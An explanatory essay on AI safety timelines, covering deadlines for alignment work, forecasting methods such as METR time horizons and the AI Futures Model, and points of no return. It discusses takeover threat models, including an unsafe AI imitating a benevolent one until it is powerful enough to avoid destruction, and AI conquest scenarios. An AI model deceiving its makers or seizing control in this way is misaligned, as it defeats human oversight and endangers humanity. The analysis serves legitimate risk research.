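# Timelines to Unfriendly AI and the Deadline for Safety Work

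## What it means to treat dangerous AI as a deadline

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field works on preventing a harm that has not happened yet, in which an AI system outthinks people, pursues goals that conflict with theirs and takes control of events. Many of those who expect such a system treat its arrival as a deadline. They estimate when it will come and whether the research needed to make it safe will be finished by then. If it looks as though it won't, they try to speed up the research or delay the system's arrival.

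### Friendly and unfriendly AI

The older terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "friendly" for AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. Because he meant the definition to hold for systems far beyond human ability, he ruled out any safety method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, added that the benevolent motives must stay stable while the AI improves itself. This is demanding because such a system might make a million successive changes to its own code, which must all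 avoid catastrophic effects.

Unfriendly AI, or dangerous AI, is AI that has goals in conflict with human welfare and enough power to take control from humanity. A faulty loan-scoring program does harm, but it isn't powerful enough to meet this definition. Yudkowsky and colleagues attributed the danger to indifference. People need scarce resources to live, and an AI with other uses for the world's energy could make human survival unlikely without any ill will. Researchers now rarely use the term "friendly AI" and mostly call the work towards it alignment.

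### Timelines, deadlines and windows

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of ability or effect. People often shorten it to a single year, which leaves out how uncertain the date is. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) reported a fall 2023 poll in which most of its researchers said when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The median answer was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. Someone who plans to finish at the median of their own timeline accepts an even chance of being late.

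The deadline is the date after which further safety work can no longer change the outcome. It depends on when dangerous AI arrives but may fall on a different date. The window is the usable time or research effort between now and the deadline, and effort can grow without adding time. If 200 researchers have ten years left, they have 2,000 researcher-years of effort, and doubling the staff would raise that to 4,000 but still leave ten years.

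Whether that matters depends on the kind of work. On a building site, more bricklayers will finish any one floor of a tower sooner, because each can take a stretch of wall. This is parallel work. But however large the crew, nobody can start the fifth floor until the fourth can bear weight, which makes the order of floors serial work. The serial depth of a research problem is the length of its longest chain of steps that people must take one after another.

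*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The essay *A note about differential technological development* gives an example in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 belong to four problems that each take 25 years of consecutive work, no matter how many people join in. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the four problems won't be solved in time, even if the change that sped it up also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. The essay places studies of how existing AI systems behave nearer the parallel end, since many people can make observations at once, and work that needs the right concepts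 or a new theory nearer the serial end.

### Where the framing comes from

By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, with no deadline for safety work in mind. They assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality, which Yudkowsky later came to think was completely wrong. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and recognizing their danger. The institute turned to alignment around 2003.

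*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already describes two research efforts, with the more dangerous one setting the deadline. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that falls over time, because more computing power makes up for less insight. He treated the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of friendliness as constant, since faster chips do not help anyone understand the problem. In 2001 he thought the falling line was still above the flat one, so anybody clever enough to build an AI on the computers of the day would probably be clever enough to make it friendly. The lines would later cross, and people who could not make an AI safe would then be able to build one. With enough computing power, somebody might even do so by accident.

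He concluded at the time that friendly AI should be created soon after computers first made AI feasible. He expected the safety work to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project, so a careful team would lose little ground to a careless one. But once computing power became too plentiful, a project that skipped the safety work would win, and humanity might survive with ten leading projects in the race but not with a hundred.

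By 2010 the concern had shifted to the final stage of the race. Yudkowsky and colleagues started from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines able to improve their own design would soon far surpass human intelligence. They warned that the first AI with humanlike research abilities might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. They also feared an arms race won by the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed. They doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty, and proposed starting early on research whose benefits compound.

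Yudkowsky (2013) explicitly treated unfriendly AI (UFAI) as a deadline in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a post of June 12, 2013. He described the future as essentially a race between friendly AI (FAI) and UFAI, and wished for "worlds in which the default timelines to UFAI terminate in 2055 instead of 2035." He suspected that a fast-growing economy would help UFAI more than FAI. He now thought that the most likely reason for failure was the total serial depth of the research. Twelve years earlier he had considered safety work a modest addition and wanted haste, but he had come to see it as the main obstacle and wanted delay.

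The philosopher Nick Bostrom shared this sense of urgency and called the last chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* "Crunch time". An online reading group went through the book section by section and reached that chapter in *Superintelligence 29*.

Anyone who believes a race will decide the outcome can try to win it, and MIRI's early plan was to build the friendly AI itself. Wei Dai argued against the plan at the time, and in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) he maintains that people could have seen it was bad before they knew how hard alignment would be. A small team working fast and in secret has no outsiders to catch its mistakes. Even when cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to check, they have found years later that an assumption was wrong. One person who replied to Dai said that nobody should build such AI, but that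 if somebody is going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the race altogether on the grounds that AI researchers understand too little of what they are making for it to matter who wins.

### The four assumptions

Treating dangerous AI as a deadline commits a person to four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

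One assumption is that some event cannot be undone. There has to be a point after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, and it may come before any visible takeover. A very large disaster that people can repair afterwards is not a deadline in this sense. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a reason why people might miss that point. An unsafe AI could imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it. It would count against the assumption if smaller failures exposed dangerous systems while people could still shut down, retrain or contain them.

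Treating dangerous AI as a deadline also assumes that its arrival date is mostly determined by people who are not doing safety work, such as AI companies, chipmakers, investors and governments. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that most earlier research treated the date as fixed and inevitable, and tried to predict it, paying less attention to which date would be best. The report also explains that careful people might not be the ones to set the date, because a safe superintelligence requires solving two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while an unsafe one requires solving only the first. One way to test the assumption is to ask how far the date would move if every safety researcher stopped work tomorrow, or published only what could not help anybody build stronger systems. Another is to ask whether companies need the results of safety research to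 make products that work, since safety researchers would then be helping to set their own deadline.

Treating dangerous AI as a deadline also assumes that the decisive safety work has to come before the point of no return, and early enough to be of use. This is less obvious than it sounds, because late work has advantages. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer. Advanced AI could also do some of the research. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* proposed the term "alignment escape velocity" for a situation in which people use each generation of aligned AI to work out how to align a more capable one before anyone builds it. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that not every challenge created by a burst of AI-driven research can be left to future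 AI systems, since some decisions will arrive in quick succession and be hard to reverse. Whether the assumption holds depends on how much of the necessary work can wait for more capable systems and how much time will remain once they exist.

Finally, the work must take time that money cannot fully replace. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that adding researchers speeds up progress only as far as someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results, since two teams doing the same research produce almost nothing extra. *Aligning adds time* makes the point specific enough for readers to vote on. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, while the other takes every shortcut.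 It proposes that the careful project will typically need at least 50 percent more serial time or two years more, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes one year, the careful one takes at least eighteen months; if it takes ten years, the careful one takes at least twelve. Researchers could test the wider assumption directly by measuring how the time to finish a piece of safety research changes as competent people join. If twice as many people reliably finished in half the time, there could still be a deadline, but a program with enough money could meet even a near one.

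What people believe about these assumptions affects where they put their money and careers. A funder who expects fifty years can pay for theory that takes a generation to mature, while one who expects five will want results that apply to systems much like the present ones. In 2023, MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research because it had grown more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless policy gave it more time. It began enlarging its communications team. It wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to create an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if policymakers later chose to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained the decision in terms of a deadline, saying the organization doubted that humanity would solve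 alignment "in time". Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Anyone who wants a later deadline also has to consider whether economic growth is desirable, since it might bring the deadline closer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he had several ideas for raising a country's growth rate but hesitated to promote them because they might work.

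## How the arrival date is estimated

The years 2035 and 2055 in Yudkowsky's post were only illustrations, but other people have since tried to calculate a date. They forecast when AI will reach a certain level of ability rather than when it will become dangerous, because danger depends partly on a system's goals, and nobody can predict those from charts of past progress.

### Milestones

Much of the current debate uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating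 AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AC could write the code for any experiment a researcher described. To be an SAR, it would also need research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. A company has limited computing power for experiments, so a researcher who chooses well gets more out of it.

The definitions of AC and SAR depend on what a company would give up, which avoids arguments about whether a machine understands its work. But a company is unlikely to face that exact choice, so outsiders have to judge from indirect signs whether an AI has reached either milestone. None of the three milestones is harmful by definition, since a perfectly obedient TED-AI would still be a TED-AI. Forecasters watch for the SAR because it could take over the design of its own successors, and ability might then rise very fast. The date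 when an AI reaches any of these milestones may differ from the date when people lose control, if they ever do.

### Dividing the compute needed by its growth

For several years the best-known forecast was Ajeya Cotra's, completed in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back on her method. Cotra asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how quickly AI companies were approaching that number. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10^23 operations. Nobody knew the figure for human-level AI, so she made five plausible guesses, which she called biological anchors, and took a weighted average. One line of reasoning was that an AI as smart as a human might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain.

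Better algorithms let a company train the same AI with fewer operations, so Cotra worked with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time left is

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available now) ÷ log *g*.

Cotra's answer fell in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

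Even 2043 now looks late to many forecasters, mainly because of *g*. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of both forecasts with newer data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But they had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and they had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute. On Epoch AI's figures, the number of operations grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, which closes the gap in a little under 12 years. If efficiency grew by only 30 percent a year and nothing else changed, it would take 18 years.

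Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Over seven years, researchers had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because improving on a narrow test with a clear score is easier. Later research found that the apparent pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task.

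The estimate of the compute needed to build the AI was also a guess. It relied on a biological anchor, such as the computing power of the human brain, and nobody can check whether the anchor is right before the AI exists. Later methods mostly replace the anchor with something people can measure in today's systems, such as the length of the tasks they complete.

### Asking people

Surveys can estimate the arrival date without a model. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the same question had given a date of 2060. But when the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been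 similar. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting the near future, have expected advanced AI to arrive later. In a survey from before the latest wave of AI agents, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2081.

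On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people can revise their predictions as news arrives, but the questions must be ones that a judge can settle. One long-running Metaculus question defined "weakly general" AI by four tests, including a school mathematics exam and the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could pass all four and still be far from an SAR.

All these figures predate the rapid progress of 2026. They are also less independent of the other methods than they appear, because respondents read published forecasts too.

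### Extending the length of tasks

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure of AI ability that forecasters could extrapolate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR staff timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then had AI models attempt them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, this was around 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

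The doubling time has since shortened. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early 2026 revision, the horizons of recent models were doubling about every three and a half months, which is tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change by fitting rival curves to four measures of ability and comparing how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If so, part of the speed-up may come from one change in technique.

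To estimate when AC will arrive, a forecaster also has to decide what time horizon it would have. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo thought it would need to complete tasks of about one year at 80 percent success, down from the three years he had previously required. He put the doubling time at four months. METR then estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings longer, so at a steady four months per doubling a model would reach it about 30 months later, in mid-2028. Using the 80 percent horizon would give a later date, because the model's starting horizon would be shorter. Requiring three years instead of one adds about six months. Going back to the seven-month doubling time adds nearly two years.

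The starting point is uncertain as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, its ends are about 15 months apart. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, few of the rest were long, and METR had often estimated how long those would take people without timing anyone. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, that forecast already seemed much too conservative to her.

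METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. It describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result. It is much harder for a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. If research taste depends on that kind of judgment, the time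 horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling while the SAR remained some way off.

### Extending the speed-up in coding

The AI Futures Project came to prefer coding uplift to time horizons as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) explained that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution, which they assume grows exponentially.

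Kokotajlo, for example, estimated current uplift at 2, a remainder of 1, and thought an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20, a remainder of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which puts an AC in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

The estimated date depends much more on current uplift than on the target. The group's fuller model puts AC at an uplift of 32, which would move the date only to about September 2028. If current uplift is 1.04, the same calculation ends in spring 2030. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because a METR study of developers had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, since developers who expected AI to help them had been less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

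Most of the higher uplift figures come from staff surveys. Uplift reported by Anthropic employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

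The meaning of an uplift of 4 is not obvious. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one reading, in which Anthropic would find its AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour on the clock. It calls this very unlikely. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. On one version of the value question, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Extending that series would give a far later AC than the Anthropic surveys do.

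Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using data on code output. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this increase into several standard economic models of how coding combines with other research work, and every model implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that code has not become wordier. Others at METR disagreed with him.

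### The AI Futures Model

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace. AI that helps with AI research could break this assumption by speeding up the development of its successor. The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation that includes this feedback. Its research output depends on coding labor, compute for experiments and research taste. Research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and allows a more capable AI. That AI then speeds up further research by supplying more coding labor and, eventually, better research taste.

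The effect is small while AI does little of the research, so the simulated path at first looks much like an ordinary exponential, then steepens as AI takes over more tasks. In August the group added to the simulation the time needed to train a new model with each improved algorithm, which made the fastest simulated takeoffs less likely.

The model still requires an estimate of how capable an AC would be. The group bases this estimate on time horizons, coding uplift, or the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The leading models were gaining about 15 points a year. In the revenue method, the forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have on reaching AC, and the model converts that guess into a level of ability. The result is rough because revenue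 also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Revenue might also stop tracking ability as closely as it has so far.

The three approaches gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters would be, because he guessed the parameters for all three approaches himself. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have favored values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

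They also adjusted the model's answers by hand. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent. After these adjustments, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Each forecaster's own range of likely dates was wider than the roughly two-year gap between these medians. Lifland, for example, left a one-in-ten chance that AC would come after October 2070. All three were forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, with no government or company holding it back.

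### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the companies developing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an estimate for one of them. Anthropic had let METR staff spend eleven weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

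The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the ECI, with scores for its unreleased models. Since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

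METR first considered whether training compute explained why progress had sped up, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays METR's reasoning that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though people were still in charge and mostly used AI as an assistant.

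Staff reported more dramatic gains in informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat. Employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. It thought it might also be underestimating future progress if AI took over more of the research. It saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would halt progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about such limits several times during the study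 and was not confident.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

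### The forecast of November 10, 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They first estimated how much AI alone had sped up progress, which they call AI-attributable acceleration. They used a factor of about 1.7, or 2^0.8, which assumes that AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI makes employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs compute, so more productive employees speed up overall progress by a smaller factor.

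A 1.7-fold acceleration put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published in 2025. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

They then estimated the SAR date in several ways:

| Method | Basis of the forecast | SAR date |
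|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Changing share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Growth in how much extra uplift each point on the index brings | July or December 2027 |
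| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July or September, depending on how the forecaster treats uncertainty in its parameters. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if the forecaster takes staff reports at face value. It gives July if the forecaster assumes that AI made no meaningful contribution until a year ago, because the trend is steeper if the whole speed-up happened within twelve months.

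The February date comes from running the AI Futures Model many times with different parameter values, keeping only the runs in which AI-attributable acceleration reaches 1.7 in November 2026, and taking the median SAR date among them. In most of these runs, an AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The runs also include the effect of further automation, which the simple extrapolation of research taste leaves out. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because the runs that met both conditions tended to have slower growth.

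Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it depends heavily on one measurement. With Kokotajlo's parameters, it discards more than 96 percent of the runs and keeps those that the forecasters had considered least likely. Assuming the same 80 percent share, METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration would put the part due to AI at about 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, AI would contribute about as much as Greenblatt had expected. The five simple methods are also not independent, since several use data from Anthropic, and its staff's reports appear more than once.

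Overall, all the forecasters now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They were forecasting with their earlier model, which they had adjusted to fit the acceleration it had failed to predict. They had looked for the reason it failed but had reached no firm conclusion.

### How the forecasts have moved

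In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They added a note that November explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. When the scenario was published, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research starts to accelerate itself, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. His co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

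At the end of December 2025, the group pushed its dates back by about three years. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the delay, with Kokotajlo now saying "around 2030" and superintelligence following in 2034. The dates then moved earlier again in three steps. The medians below are for different milestones, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
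|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder (somewhat stronger than AC) in 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR in 2027, previously about 2030 |

The forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later, rather than keeping them the same distance away, as AI forecasters are often suspected of doing. They gave reasons each time. In spring they cited new time horizon data and how impressed they were by Opus 4.6, and in November they cited METR's report. But the shifts were large. Kokotajlo's date for AC moved about two years closer in the eleven months after December 2025, and Lifland's SAR median moved about three years between August and November alone. These shifts are larger than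 many of the differences between forecasters that people argue over. A median from this group will probably move by a year or more before any safety work planned around it is finished.

The scoring of *AI 2027* shows that the result can also depend heavily on the measure. In early 2026 the group judged that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised that to 70 to 90 percent. But in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the group's own estimate of uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By November, reality was five months ahead of the scenario on a measure of acceleration. AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, but the measures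 also differed, and a forecaster's view of whether the scenario was on schedule would have depended on which one they tracked.

### Forecasters with later dates

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the new forecast but not with all of it. In a later post, he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under." Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. He thought superintelligence in 2027 was a real possibility, but worried that some people had begun to treat it as the expected outcome. He was cautious partly because, when growth feeds on itself, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date a long way.

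Ramez Naam rejected the extrapolations more thoroughly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. He found that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's measurements greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete at work. At one doubling every four months, a 32-fold overestimate would mean a delay of 20 months, which is a lot for a forecast of 2027 but not for one of 2050. Naam's more important finding is that the gap was growing. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success rose much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the estimated date will keep moving later. Naam thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that real work is messier.

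Naam's argument and METR's finding don't directly contradict each other, because he measured how long a task AI can complete at work and METR measured how fast a company's models were improving. AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks well while people handled the long ones. But an SAR would have to handle the long tasks without people, so Naam's data matter more for the SAR date than for the 1.7.

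Some people with later dates, including Lifland, have revised them since METR's report, and Mowshowitz describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moving towards earlier dates. Most of the much later estimates predate the report, as does Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which argued that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. In the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, the main debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates belong mostly to people who expect the present approach to AI to fail. Faster progress on benchmarks gives them little reason to change their minds, because they doubt that it leads to general intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for spreading the probability across a wide range of dates.

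Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even among people who worry about AI taking control, most thought the extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months. It quotes a skeptic, who said METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who finds the report alarming but asked for much more concrete evidence. Releasing that evidence could bring the arrival date closer. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

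## From an arrival date to the time left for safety work

Safety researchers can't tell how long they have just from a forecast that an SAR will arrive in 2027. Some other event might make their work useless, and it could come before or after the SAR. They also have to finish early enough for someone to use what they find.

### Which event closes the window

One candidate for the deadline is the day when AI systems take political control and hold a monopoly on force. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), argued that people planning careers in AI safety should care about an earlier date, the point of no return, after which they can no longer reduce the risk by much. He thought it might come years before anyone deployed a superhuman AI.

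In one scenario, a company has built a superhuman agent and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors are about to build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. AI conquest may take years, but nobody can prevent it any more. In a second, fairly weak AI systems are making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public life so tribal that governments and AI projects ignore all warnings.

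Only the first example requires a superhuman AI to exist already. The examples also rule out different kinds of work. Once persuasion tools have ruined public debate, for instance, it is too late to start a political movement. A research team could still discover how to align AI, but might find nobody willing to use the method. The political examples are less convincing as points of no return, because an accident can change public opinion quickly and make a government act on a risk it had ignored.

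After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz listed the different dates that people might mean by a timeline: when AI reaches some ability, when it has some effect on the physical world, when humans have in practice dropped out of AI research, when the point of no return arrives, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. People confuse these dates. When Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months, readers asked what being in control meant. One observed that some people use such phrases for extinction and others for something much milder.

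The handover of research to AI matters most to people whose safety methods depend on humans checking each model. Rodriguez explains that as rounds of development get faster, there is less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI that can build its own successors might increase the risk that humans lose control.

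Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company could pass that deadline before anyone has finished measuring how fast its research is moving. In August 2026 it did not believe it had reached the deadline, but Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who thought, from METR's report, that it seemed to have passed it already.

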